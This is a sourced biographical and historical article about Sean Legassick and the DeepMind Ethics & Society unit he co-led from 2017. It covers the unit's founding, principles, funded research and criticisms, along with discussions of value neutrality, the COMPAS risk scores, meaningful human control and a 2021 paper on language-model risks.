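# Sean Legassick: career and work on AI ethics at DeepMind

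## Legassick's career before 2017

Sean Legassick and Verity Harding led DeepMind Ethics & Society, a research unit on the social and ethical effects of artificial intelligence (AI) that the London company DeepMind launched on 3 October 2017. They explained the unit's purpose in a short blog post, *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (Legassick and Harding, 2017). Legassick's name appears mainly in that post and in press coverage from the days around it. He also co-authored a 2021 paper on the risks of language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text.

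The blog post has no biography of either signatory. What is known about Legassick's earlier career comes from a few words in each of three news stories and the caption of a group photograph. Readers need to know what kind of company DeepMind was at the time, and why its ethics had become news, to understand these sources.

### DeepMind in 2017

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and was its chief executive. The company developed general-purpose algorithms that learn a task from data or practice instead of following rules written for that task. It was best known for deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. DeepMind used this technique in AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. According to the Royal Academy of Engineering's profile *Dr Demis Hassabis FREng*, the win came a decade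 earlier than experts had expected, and the company had published more than 100 peer-reviewed papers, three of them in *Nature*.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, the date in *Demis Hassabis*, a biography on the British government's website. The reported price was £400 million, as Business Insider noted in *Google DeepMind has a new head of security*. (The company has been called Google DeepMind since 2023.)

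Google reportedly agreed to establish an ethics committee as part of its deal to buy DeepMind. TechCentral.ie, in *Google's DeepMind launches ethics unit* (2017), attributed this to sources who had spoken to the news site The Information. It also cited *The Guardian* as reporting that DeepMind would not say who sat on the committee or what it discussed, or confirm that it had officially met. Silicon Republic, also relying on *The Guardian*, wrote in *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017) that the committee had convened in early 2016. The two accounts are compatible if the committee met and DeepMind declined to confirm it.

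This board was separate from the unit that Legassick co-led. The two are easy to confuse because both dealt with ethics at DeepMind and the unit's launch revived press interest in the board. Because the board's membership is secret, it is unknown whether Legassick was involved with it.

The other piece of background is a dispute over hospital records. On 30 September 2015 the Royal Free, a National Health Service (NHS) trust that manages a London hospital, signed an agreement with Google UK Limited under which DeepMind would process about 1.6 million partial patient records. The records contained identifiable information on people who had come for treatment in the previous five years, according to Inside Privacy's *UK Hospital DeepMind Trial Failed to Comply with UK Data Protection Law*. DeepMind insisted that it was using the information to help create a life-saving app called Streams, according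 to *Google DeepMind and class action lawsuit* by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator.

In 2017 the regulator ruled that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act 1998 when it provided the records, and required the trust to sign an undertaking to change its practices. The ruling was against the hospital, which some coverage of DeepMind did not make clear. Still, in a post of 3 July 2017, DeepMind (2017) conceded that it had fallen short when it began its health work, and supported calls for much more public conversation about the use of patient data.

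Three months later, the case shaped how reporters introduced Legassick. SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017) and The Register's *DeepMind now has an ethics unit* both refer to the dispute in their headlines, The Register's by mentioning the 1.6 million patients in its full title. Both stories focused on a company in trouble over data and included only a few words about the people chosen to run the new unit. Neither connected Legassick with the hospital project.

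### A conference in January 2017

The earliest firm date placing Legassick among DeepMind's people is January 2017, nine months before the launch. That month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, held an invited conference on how to make AI beneficial, which produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, published the programme and a group photograph whose caption lists Sean Legassick in the standing row and Verity Harding in the sitting row. The programme lists a group photo on Friday 6 January, after the morning's opening talks.

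The caption lists names without employers, so it does not establish that Legassick was there for DeepMind, though that is the most likely explanation. DeepMind had a large presence. Hassabis and Shane Legg gave talks, Mustafa Suleyman sat on a panel about automation and work, and Harding, the future co-lead, was in the same picture. The presence of these people also makes it very unlikely that the caption refers to a different Sean Legassick.

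Legassick had no speaking part in the programme. Sunday morning was devoted to law, policy and ethics, with separate panels on governance, AI and law, and AI and ethics. Breakout sessions ran on two of the days, but Conn did not list the participants.

The photograph also shows the economist Jeffrey Sachs and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom The Register named in October as advisers to the unit, and Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, whose work on the social consequences of AI Legassick and Harding cited in the launch post. By the start of 2017, Legassick was attending the same meetings as researchers on whom the unit would later draw, though this is not enough to conclude that Legassick recruited anyone at the conference.

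### Technology consultant or policy adviser?

In October 2017, SiliconANGLE and The Register both used the words "technology consultant" to describe Legassick's previous work, while AI Business wrote in *Google's DeepMind Forms New AI Ethics Group* (2017) that Legassick had been a policy adviser to DeepMind.

The agreement between two of the stories is weak evidence, because they use identical wording about the same announcement and may well have taken it from a common source. The Register also got at least one date wrong, placing Google's purchase of DeepMind in September 2010, more than three years too early. The AI Business story differs from both but is more informative, because it names the organisation that Legassick advised and places the work before the co-lead post.

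The descriptions of Harding differ in much the same way. SiliconANGLE wrote that Harding had led public policy for Google's European business. AI Business described Harding as a former policy manager at DeepMind and a former special adviser to Nick Clegg, once Britain's deputy prime minister. These are plausibly successive jobs, from which each reporter picked what seemed most telling. Legassick's two labels could also describe successive jobs.

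"Consultant" and "policy adviser" could refer to the same work, since the first describes the terms on which someone works and the second describes the subject. A consultant with a technical background whom DeepMind engaged to advise on policy would fit both. AI Business wrote that Harding had been a manager "at" DeepMind and Legassick an adviser "to the firm", which slightly suggests that he was not on staff. This is weak evidence, because it rests on a preposition in a news story and staff can be advisers too. Still, the best guess is that Legassick first worked for DeepMind on policy from outside, and then moved to running the unit with Harding.

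The labels suggest different qualifications for that job. A technology consultant has to understand technical systems well enough to advise an organisation on them and explain them to people who do not build them. Those skills would be useful in a unit meant to bring engineers together with philosophers and economists, but they do not imply training in ethics or a record of academic research. A policy adviser to DeepMind would have been familiar with the company and with the questions that regulators and the public were asking it. Policy work can mean dealing with governments or drafting a company's own rules, and AI Business did not specify which Legassick did.

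The evidence only partly supports seeing the two appointments as a deliberate pairing, with Harding providing political expertise and Legassick technical expertise. Harding's role in it is well supported, but the evidence for Legassick's depends on his description as a "technology consultant", and AI Business reported that he had also worked on policy.

### Was Legassick a software engineer?

Many technology consultants do not write software, and advising on policy is a different occupation from software engineering, so neither label identifies Legassick as a software engineer. None of the three reports credits him with a program, a product or technical research at DeepMind.

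In the launch post, Legassick and Harding wrote of their responsibility "as scientists developing AI technologies". Harding came from government and public policy, so the phrase describes DeepMind as a whole, in whose name they were writing, and is no evidence of what Legassick himself did there. He may have had an engineering career before DeepMind, which would fit with his later work as a technology consultant, but a claim that he did engineering work at DeepMind would need separate evidence.

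### When Legassick came to DeepMind

AI Business put the advisory work before October 2017 but did not say when it began or how long it lasted. The same story reported that the unit had been in development for 18 months, since about April 2016, but did not name the people who had planned it. Legassick may have been among them from the beginning, or may have joined when much of the design was already in place. The conference photograph dates the connection with DeepMind to the first week of January 2017 at the latest, but only if Legassick was there on DeepMind's behalf.

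There is no firm date for anything in Legassick's career before that week. The three news stories name no earlier employer, no project and no client other than DeepMind, so the length of Legassick's consulting career and the kind of technology it dealt with remain unknown.

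## How DeepMind Ethics & Society was founded and organised

Legassick and Harding wrote in the launch post that DeepMind drew up the unit's research principles with its outside advisers, the Fellows, and with other academics and civil society groups. This work was part of the 18 months of preparation before the unit's public launch.

The unit was meant to do its own research, starting to publish in 2018, and to fund research elsewhere. It began with nine partner universities, non-profits and charities. According to BrainStation's *DeepMind's New Research Team is Diving into AI Ethics*, they included the University of Bath's Institute for Policy Research and the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank.

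### Staff and Fellows

The unit opened with eight full-time staff, and DeepMind wanted about 25 within a year. Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* describes the eight as researchers, while BrainStation describes them as technologists. Science Trends' *Google's DeepMind launches AI ethics research unit* gives only six people, with backgrounds in areas like ethics, law and philosophy. Six is probably a mistake, since it is also the number of Fellows, and International Business Times also reported eight staff. Science Trends was probably right about the backgrounds, since DeepMind's later *Safety and Ethics* page described the team as ethicists and policy researchers who worked closely with the company's AI researchers.

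The six Fellows were:

- Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford known for work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival
- Diane Coyle, an economist at the University of Manchester
- Edward W. Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton
- Christiana Figueres, a climate change expert who convened the campaign Mission 2020
- James Manyika, chair of the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey
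- Jeffrey Sachs, an economist who directed Columbia University's Earth Institute

Gizmodo named the first four, Silicon Republic added Manyika, and Science Trends added Sachs. The group leaned towards economics and public policy.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Artificial intelligence, ethics and public confidence* (2017) quotes DeepMind as writing that the Fellows would "help provide oversight, critical feedback and guidance" for the unit's research strategy and work programme. This role gave the Fellows no say over DeepMind's products.

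### Harding's background and the division of work

Harding read history at Oxford from 2003 to 2006, then went to Harvard on a scholarship. She was a special adviser to Nick Clegg until 2013, working on digital privacy, national security and human rights, according to Pembroke College, Oxford's *Why AI Needs You*. According to a University of Cambridge biography, she then became head of security policy for Google in Europe, where she dealt with online extremism and encryption, and later DeepMind's first global head of public policy. SiliconANGLE had described the Google job more broadly.

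Harding and Legassick were both co-leads, but how they divided the work is undocumented. Later biographies of Harding describe some of Harding's duties but do not mention Legassick. The University of Cambridge credits Harding with co-founding both the unit and the Partnership on AI, an industry-led non-profit. Jesus College, Cambridge's *Verity Harding* calls Harding the founder of DeepMind's Policy and Partnerships team, which it describes in nearly the same words that the launch post used for the unit. College biographies cover one person's career, so the omission of Legassick is not evidence that Legassick contributed little. The biographies make it likely that Harding handled much of the contact with governments and with the Partnership on AI, but they give no reason to assume that Legassick handled the technical side.

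### Principles and research themes

The unit published five principles, which Digital Watch's *DeepMind launches Ethics & Society Unit* lists by name. Science Trends and Tom's Hardware's *DeepMind Will Research How To Keep AI Under Control, For Society's Benefit* explain what each involved:

1. **Social benefit.** AI should serve the social and environmental good worldwide, and the research should look at how.
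2. **Rigorous and evidence-based.** The unit would submit its work to peer review.
3. **Transparent and open.** The unit would disclose its partners and projects, give grants without restrictions and make no attempt to influence the results. Researchers who worked with it would disclose any money they had received from it.
4. **Diverse and interdisciplinary.** The unit would bring in people from outside the technical fields.
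5. **Collaborative and inclusive.** It would support public as well as academic debate.

The commitments to peer review and unrestricted grants are rules for a research unit and place no limits on what DeepMind's engineers may build. Gizmodo therefore misread at least the principles with specific commitments when it presented the five principles as duties of DeepMind's scientists and developers. SiliconANGLE reported that the unit would also write ethical guidelines for DeepMind's own work, but those guidelines are separate from the five principles.

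The unit also set out six research areas. For one of them, managing AI risk, BrainStation reported the unit's own question: what new dangers to society appear when AI systems start to interact with one another and with existing human systems? For four others, launch coverage and the projects that DeepMind went on to fund supply an example:

- **Privacy, transparency and fairness.** How can developers stop a system from discriminating by race when its data leave race out but include things that go with it, such as the quality of local housing? Science Trends used this case.
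- **Economic impact.** Would an unconditional payment to everyone be a good answer to automation? DeepMind funded a project at Bath on this.
- **Governance and accountability.** What explanation can people demand when an automated system makes a decision about them? This was the subject of a project at Oxford, described in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Explainable and accountable algorithms and automated decision-making in Europe*.
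- **AI morality and values.** What should a self-driving car do when it cannot avoid an accident? The example is SiliconANGLE's, which had Google's sister company Waymo in mind.

Tom's Hardware gave the remaining area only as "other complex challenges".

### The unit, the ethics board and the Partnership on AI

DeepMind was involved with several ethics bodies in 2017, and reporters sometimes mixed them up. DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman told Wired that the secret ethics board dealt with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. Quartz, which reported the remark, put that goal 10 to 30 years away. The unit was supposed to study AI's effects on society more broadly, including those people were already feeling. Their remits overlapped, though. Bostrom, whose best-known work is about the dangers of superintelligence, was a Fellow of the unit, and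 the unit's question about keeping people in control applies to future systems at least as much as to those of 2017.

DeepMind had also set up a panel of nine independent experts in February 2016 to review its work with the NHS. Science Trends reported that reviewers including Richard Horton, editor of *The Lancet*, would check the ethics unit's conclusions. This looks like a confusion with the NHS panel, whose reviewers Suleyman had mentioned in an interview quoted in the same article.

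DeepMind Ethics & Society had its own staff at DeepMind, whereas DeepMind did not direct the Partnership on AI. The Partnership aimed to develop good practice for the whole field, and its founding members were DeepMind, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. In October 2017 it was still looking for an executive director, according to TechCentral.ie. Quartz complained that it had done little since May except retweet its board members.

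### What the unit did

The sources that name Legassick as co-lead date from the unit's launch, while most of the unit's known activity took place in 2018 and 2019. How much of that activity was Legassick's work is unknown.

The unit's first activities were public events. Soon after the launch, it hosted a discussion at the WIRED Festival in Britain on how to maximise the benefits of AI and minimise its harms. Joy Buolamwini gave the opening keynote, on algorithmic bias, according to MIT Media Lab's *Poet of Code @ WIRED Festival UK*. On 4 October, the day after the launch, the Royal Society (2017) announced that it and DeepMind would produce a series of public lectures on AI research and its consequences. The lectures ran throughout 2018 under the title *You and AI* (Royal Society). There was a clear need for the lectures, since an earlier study for the society had found that only one in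 ten people in Britain recognised the term "machine learning".

The best-documented project is the Forum for Ethical AI. The Royal Society for the encouragement of Arts, Manufactures and Commerce (RSA), a different body from the Royal Society, ran it with funding from DeepMind. The RSA first announced several citizens' juries on AI in criminal justice and in democratic debate, in which small groups of members of the public would question experts, discuss a problem at length and reach a conclusion.

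Before the jury met, the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,074 British adults in April 2018. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, the project's first report, by Balaram, Greenham and Leonard, 32% of people knew that organisations used AI to make decisions. Only 9% knew about automated decision systems in criminal justice, and 60% opposed their use there and in the workplace. The report's acknowledgements thank DeepMind's "Ethics & Society programme" for its support and name one employee, Brittany Smith, but neither co-lead, so a member of staff may have managed the partnership from day to day.

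In the end, one jury of 25 to 29 people met over four days in 2018. The RSA's *Democratising decisions about technology*, published in October 2019, gives the question they considered: "Under what conditions, if any, is it appropriate to use automated decision systems?" The cases came from recruitment, healthcare and criminal justice, so democratic debate was no longer a main topic. Jurors broadly supported AI in the NHS, an institution they trusted, but worried that data collected to train a system might be used for something else, such as decisions on insurance claims. They wanted independent outside audits and suggested a legal right to an explanation and an appeal. DeepMind commissioned the jury but, according to the RSA, had no part in designing or running it. That fits the promise not to influence results, as does the fact that the jurors' demands were inconvenient for an AI company.

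DeepMind also paid for university research. *Basic Income, Automation, and Labour Market Change* (Martinelli, 2019) reports on a project at Bath that ran from January 2018 to July 2019 and was funded by "an unrestricted gift from Google DeepMind". Martinelli saw potential in basic income as a response to redundant skills, low wages and insecure work, according to the University of Bath's *IPR publishes new report on basic income, automation and labour market change*. Bath was one of the unit's launch partners, and this is the clearest case of such a partnership leading to published research.

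Most of the amounts are unknown, but DeepMind gave the Partnership on AI £250,000 for a research fellowship on diversity in AI teams, according to the Partnership's *Researching Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion in the Field of AI*. DeepMind also helped to find and screen candidates. The unit's principles suggest that a funder should be less involved, although choosing a researcher is different from influencing the findings. It is unclear whether the unit's rules applied, because the announcement credits DeepMind without mentioning the unit and quotes Thore Graepel, who led a DeepMind research group.

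DeepMind kept its promises to hold public events and to fund outside research. Its promise that the unit would publish original work from 2018 is harder to judge, because the RSA and Bath reports are by people at those institutions and evidence of papers by the unit's own staff that year is missing. A later headcount to compare with the target of 25 is also missing.

### Could a company study its own effects?

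The most serious criticism was that the unit belonged to the company whose technology it was meant to examine. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics expected it to be an important source of knowledge but thought an internal unit would lack the independence needed for public confidence. Silicon Republic reported that Natasha Lomas of TechCrunch saw a contradiction in a business funding ethics research on a technology it hoped to profit from. Quartz found no sign that the unit would look at DeepMind's own work. Gizmodo asked what would happen if the unit advised against an application that Google expected to be profitable.

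In the interview quoted by Science Trends, Suleyman predicted that people would ask "Isn't this just in-housing", said he shared the usual critics' concerns, and expected to find in a year's time that some things had been wrong. Legassick and Harding wrote that they hoped to challenge assumptions, "including our own". These replies are candid, but they only express attitudes. The principles are a stronger answer because their provisions for peer review, disclosure and unrestricted grants could protect the research from interference. They could not make DeepMind act on the research, however, so Gizmodo's question went unanswered.

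DeepMind's funding of the Oxford Internet Institute tested the disclosure rule. Williams (2019) reported in *How Big Tech funds the debate on AI ethics* that DeepMind had committed money to a project there on explainable and accountable algorithms. Sandra Wachter led the project, which began in January 2018 and also supported some of Brent Mittelstadt's work. Williams found that two papers by Wachter and Mittelstadt on algorithmic accountability, published after the project began, did not acknowledge DeepMind's funding. When asked for papers that did acknowledge money from Google or DeepMind, the institute produced four, all written or published in or after April 2019. It refused to disclose the size of its individual grants from Google.

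DeepMind replied that it was proud to have supported Oxford through several "unrestricted donations". The institute defended its academic independence and pointed out that Wachter and Mittelstadt had recently written papers that acknowledged the funding, criticised the industry and called for stricter regulation. DeepMind had not hidden the grant, since it had listed the project on its own website. But a reader of the two papers would not have known about the funding, which is what the disclosure principle was supposed to prevent.

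Unrestricted grants also do not solve the problem that the company chooses whom to fund. In January 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that European data law gives people no right to an explanation of automated decisions. According to Williams, the grants from Google and DeepMind came after that article. That order counts against the idea that the money bought the argument. Companies may still prefer to fund researchers whose views they already like, but nothing shows that DeepMind chose these researchers for that reason, and their later calls for regulation are evidence against it.

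Lomas also wanted DeepMind to name the members of its ethics board, or at least explain why it would not. In his remark about artificial general intelligence, Suleyman explained the board's purpose but not why its membership was secret, and the critics were right on this point.

The last complaint was about timing, since the launch came three months after the regulator's finding on the Royal Free. TechCentral.ie expected the announcement to help repair DeepMind's image. The news agency AFP, in IndustryWeek's *Alphabet's DeepMind Forms Ethics Unit for Artificial Intelligence* (2017), treated it as the technology sector's latest attempt to calm fears about AI. When DeepMind admitted its shortcomings that July, it also promised to keep learning how to do better. The 18 months of preparation are a better defence, because work on the unit started more than a year before the ruling. A connection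 with the hospital data is still possible, because *New Scientist* had exposed the arrangement in 2016, the year the preparations began.

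## What Legassick and Harding argued at the launch

The launch post is the main public source for Legassick's views, but he and Harding wrote it jointly for the company. They use "we", sometimes to mean DeepMind, and outsiders can't tell which of them contributed which idea. No talk or interview by Legassick alone has been found. The most detailed launch article, Temperton's *DeepMind's new AI ethics unit is the company's next big move* (Wired UK, 2017), quotes Suleyman, Coyle and Bostrom but neither co-lead. It also calls Legassick a technology consultant and gives the wrong date for Google's purchase of DeepMind. The Register has the same description and the same wrong date, probably taken from this article.

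The post is short and mostly states its premises without arguing for them. Legassick and Harding write that technology is not value neutral and that innovation does not guarantee social progress, so technologists are responsible for the effects of their work and must build in protections from the start. They say AI applications should stay under meaningful human control and serve socially beneficial purposes, and that society's priorities should shape them.

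### Value neutrality

Value neutrality is the view that a technology is neither good nor bad in itself and that moral judgement applies only to its use. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, gives the example of a knife, which can be used to murder someone or to peel an orange for a starving person. Like most philosophers of technology, Legassick and Harding rejected this view, which Miller thinks is still common among developers in their industry.

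The fullest defence of neutrality is Pitt's *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"* (2014). As Miller reconstructs the argument, if objects contain values in any non-trivial sense, people must be able to find those values by examining the objects, and they cannot. Pitt's example is the low bridges over the Long Island parkways, which the planner Robert Moses allegedly designed to keep out buses and the Black passengers who relied on them. Historians dispute the story, but Pitt's point does not depend on it being true. He argues that a blueprint gives the height of the bridge as one number among many, with nothing to mark that number as racist.

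Miller replies that a value can be present without anyone noticing it. Under Miller's test, an object embodies a value if its function is value-laden, the function needs certain physical features, and those features have no other reasonable justification. A phone chip that could only smooth the wrinkles in selfies would pass this test.

Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, has a better answer for AI. A bridge is something people made for a purpose, not the mere physical object Pitt treats it as, and historians and social scientists can find evidence of purposes and effects. Heyndels includes unintended effects, which are the subject of many complaints about AI. In 2009, for example, an HP camera tracked a white woman's face but not a Black man's.

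Heyndels also points out that the strong neutrality thesis is that objects *cannot* embody values, so one counterexample refutes it. "Technology is not value neutral" is easy to defend if it means that some technologies carry values, but much harder if it means that all do. Legassick and Harding did not specify which they meant. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) defends a broad version, arguing that any large-scale technology changes the choices people face and so the likely outcomes. A defender of neutrality could accept this, because it does not attribute the change to the technology's design. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) sets a stricter standard, requiring that the design itself give good reason to expect effects that align with a value.

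### Innovation and early protections

Legassick and Harding cited history in support of their second premise, that innovation does not guarantee progress, but gave no example. Few people dispute this premise. The serious opposing view is that free experimentation does more good than control in advance. An essay from the think tank IEET connects this view with the idea that technology is value-neutral. On this reasoning, if only the use of a technology matters, inventors should be free to invent and users can determine the consequences.

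Building protections in "from the beginning" is also difficult in practice, because developers have to choose them when they know least about the technology's effects. David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Developers cannot foresee a technology's effects early on, and by the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is expensive.

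Collingridge's answer was to prefer designs that people can easily correct. Miller's work adds a reason to start early, because objects still carry their designers' original choices after the designers are no longer involved. The premise is more convincing as a demand for ways to detect and fix harm than as a demand to anticipate all of it.

### Who is responsible?

The post moves in one sentence from denying that technology is neutral to the responsibility of technologists, but the two ideas are less closely connected than that implies. Someone who thinks guns are neutral can still blame a dealer who sells one to a man who has said he will commit murder. And finding a value in a system does not show who put it there.

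The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, and Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). When many people contribute to a harm, there may be no single person who both caused it and was at fault. In AI, one group may collect the data, another train the model and a third build the product, and a customer may then use the product for something none of them had in mind.

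Heyndels replies that ignorance can be culpable, and that people who create new technologies for wide use have a heavy duty to assess the possible harm. Nissenbaum's remedies included strict liability, under which a producer pays for harm without proof of fault. These answers work better for companies than for individual engineers, and the word "technologists" in the post could mean either. Suleyman added to the ambiguity by asking, in Temperton's interview, how to "hold an algorithm accountable", whereas Heyndels would hold human beings accountable.

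### An example: criminal-risk scores

Legassick and Harding cited "Julia Angwin's study of racism in criminal justice algorithms" without describing it. *Machine Bias*, which Angwin and colleagues published at the news organisation ProPublica in 2016, examined COMPAS, a program that American courts use to rate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Angwin's team took the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and checked who faced new charges within two years. "Higher risk" below means a medium or high score.

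| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New charge within two years | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Rated higher risk, among those with no new charge | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Rated lower risk, among those with a new charge | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| New charge, among those rated higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

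Angwin and colleagues emphasised the two middle rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher-risk rating, while white defendants who did reoffend were more likely than Black defendants who did to get a lower-risk one. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the last row was the right test, and that the score was not biased because a higher-risk rating meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

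Both sets of figures are correct. Alexandra Chouldechova explained in 2017 how they fit together, using an identity that holds for any such score:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Here *p* is the share of a group who reoffend, *v* is the share of those rated higher risk who reoffend, and *m* is the share of reoffenders rated lower risk. If a developer made *v* 60% and *m* 35% for both groups, the Broward values of *p* would still produce a false positive rate of about 46% for Black defendants and 28% for white ones. As long as *p* differs between the groups and prediction is imperfect, the developer cannot make *v*, *m* and the false positive rate all equal across them.

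The developer makes a moral decision in the design by choosing which one to give up, whether or not anyone notices. This supports the post's first premise better than the Long Island bridges do, because it does not depend on disputed intentions. It does not show that Northpointe chose wrongly, but Northpointe's defence has a weakness, because new charges are not the same as new crimes. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a score can be equally good at predicting charges and still be unfair. Legassick and Harding took Angwin's side by writing of "racism", and they did not mention Northpointe's reply.

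Applied to COMPAS, the premises would ask a good deal of its builders:

- They would publish error rates by race before any court used the score, and defend their choice of which rates to equalise.
- They would keep checking the results after release and name someone who answers for mistakes.
- Judges would get enough of the reasoning to reject a score. Northpointe kept its calculation secret.
- Defendants, as well as the courts that buy the program, would have a say in its design.

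The builders would also have to ask what the score is for, since the same score can be used to direct a person into treatment or to keep them in jail.

### Whose priorities?

The premise that "society's priorities and concerns" must shape AI is hard to apply when people want different things from a system, as courts and defendants do from a risk score. According to *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), phrases such as "building AI that benefits society" can be empty unless the speaker specifies whose values count and who bears the burdens. Otherwise, talk of human values may present the values of the few people who produce AI as if everyone shared them.

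One reply is to ask the public, as in the citizens' jury that DeepMind funded. Involve, a British charity for public participation, also ran three half-day roundtables with DeepMind in autumn 2018 on how to bring public hopes and worries about AI to decision-makers.

A company can consult people to find out whether it should build something, or to make them more comfortable with a decision it has already made. The RSA wanted citizens involved before final decisions, but it also expected engagement to improve the unfavourable figures in its survey and perhaps prevent a backlash. Legassick and Harding's premise depends on asking the public whether something should be built, but they did not write what DeepMind would do if the public said no.

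### Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control means that people continue to understand an AI system well enough, and have enough power over it, to answer for what it does. Legassick and Harding said it should apply to "all AI applications" but did not define it, writing that research was needed to understand what it meant in practice.

The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Article 36, a British non-profit, introduced it in 2013. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it more exactly in 2018, with two conditions. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The second, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in its design or use to understand both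 what it can do and their own responsibility for it.

On this account, having a person press the button is not enough for meaningful control, and not always necessary. An operator who approves each target in a few seconds and cannot check it does not have meaningful control. A commander might have it over a ship's defence system that fires automatically at incoming missiles, if the commander understands the system's limits and switches it on only where no civilian aircraft fly.

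The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers, because they do not act out of fear or anger. If he is right, insisting on human control could lead to more deaths. The usual reply is that someone must be answerable for a killing, but this is less convincing if human control means more wrongful deaths. Arkin's claim is still a conjecture about future machines, so control is the safer rule for now. But a premise about "all" applications doesn't allow for a trade-off between accountability and saving lives.

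The post does not mention weapons, although Temperton listed lethal autonomous weapons among the unit's topics and Suleyman wanted in-house specialists on them. IEET's essay uses them as a counterexample to the idea that technology is neutral, because such a weapon can kill a target that no person chose.

### Google's 2025 change on weapons

Google published its AI principles in 2018, after employees objected to its work on a Pentagon project to help weapons systems identify targets, according to Fortune (2025). *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons* reported that the principles excluded weapons and anything else built or used mainly to injure people or to directly help someone do so. Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025) reported on 4 February that Google had removed the whole passage on applications it would not pursue.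 In the new text, Google promises "appropriate human oversight", according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

Hassabis and James Manyika, by then a senior vice president at Google and formerly one of the unit's Fellows, explained the new principles in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to build AI that "supports national security". They said Google would weigh whether benefits "substantially outweigh" risks, but did not mention weapons.

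Google replaced a fixed limit on purposes with a case-by-case judgement of benefit. The change did not contradict the post's premise about control, because a weapon can be fully under human control, and the post's phrase "socially beneficial purposes" was always open to case-by-case judgement. "Appropriate" oversight is also vaguer than meaningful control, since it does not require anyone to understand the system well enough to answer for it. Nothing connects Legassick with either the 2018 pledge or its removal.

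The new wording soon had practical consequences. On 1 May 2026 the US Department of War named Google among eight companies with agreements on AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). That October, Biddle reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) that the research engineer Sofia Liguori had resigned from DeepMind over its military contracts. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes fighting the deal from inside and says Hassabis insisted that the principles "haven't changed". The principles had plainly changed since 2018, though Hassabis may have meant the values behind them.

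An agreement to supply AI for classified networks does not show that anyone is using it in autonomous weapons. But secrecy makes the tracing condition hard to check, because outsiders cannot see who understands the system or who would answer for its mistakes.

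## Legassick's work after the launch

Few public records mention Legassick after October 2017. No job title later than co-lead has turned up, nor has any talk or publication from the next four years. The next dated document is a December 2021 DeepMind paper on the risks of language models, which lists Legassick among its 23 authors.

The only firm date for Legassick as co-lead is the month of the launch. On 3 September 2019, DeepMind's *The Podcast* (2019) still listed Harding as "Co-Lead of DeepMind Ethics and Society". A co-lead normally shares the job with someone, and Legassick is the only other person known to have held it, so Legassick may well have still been co-lead then. But Harding could have kept the title after the shared arrangement ended, or someone else could have taken Legassick's place.

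### Co-author of a paper on language models

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) described 21 ways language models could harm people or society. The team worked on the paper from autumn 2020 to summer 2021, finishing more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The best-known language model at the time was OpenAI's GPT-3, and few members of the public had used anything like it.

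Legassick is listed 21st among the authors, with DeepMind as the affiliation and no job title. The paper has no statement of who did what, so only co-authorship is certain, and none of the ideas can safely be credited to Legassick in particular. Machine-learning papers often put senior people at the end of the list, and Legassick comes between Isaac and Geoffrey Irving, with the philosopher Iason Gabriel last. That position would fit an advisory or supervisory role, but this is only a guess from the order of names. The acknowledgements separately thank people who commented on drafts, including DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, so Legassick presumably did more than comment.

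### How the authors found and sorted the risks

Weidinger and colleagues collected risks from research on AI ethics, AI safety, linguistics, and race and gender, from news stories and civil society groups, and from their own experience, without running experiments. They grouped the risks into six areas and illustrated most of them with an invented exchange between a person and a model. They labeled 11 of the 21 risks "observed", meaning already well documented, and the rest "anticipated", meaning they needed further study.

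| Risk area | Observed | Anticipated |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Stereotypes and unfair discrimination; norms that exclude people; toxic language; worse performance for some groups and languages | None |
| Information hazards | Leaking private information | Correctly inferring private information; revealing other sensitive information |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; material harm from bad advice, as in medicine or law; leading users into unethical or illegal acts | None |
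| Malicious uses | None | Cheaper disinformation; fraud and scams; code for cyberattacks or weapons; surveillance and censorship |
| Human-computer interaction | Stereotypes from giving an assistant a gender or ethnicity | Over-reliance on human-like systems; exploiting users' trust |
| Automation, access and environment | Environmental cost of running models; unequal access to the benefits | Greater inequality and worse jobs; damage to creative work |

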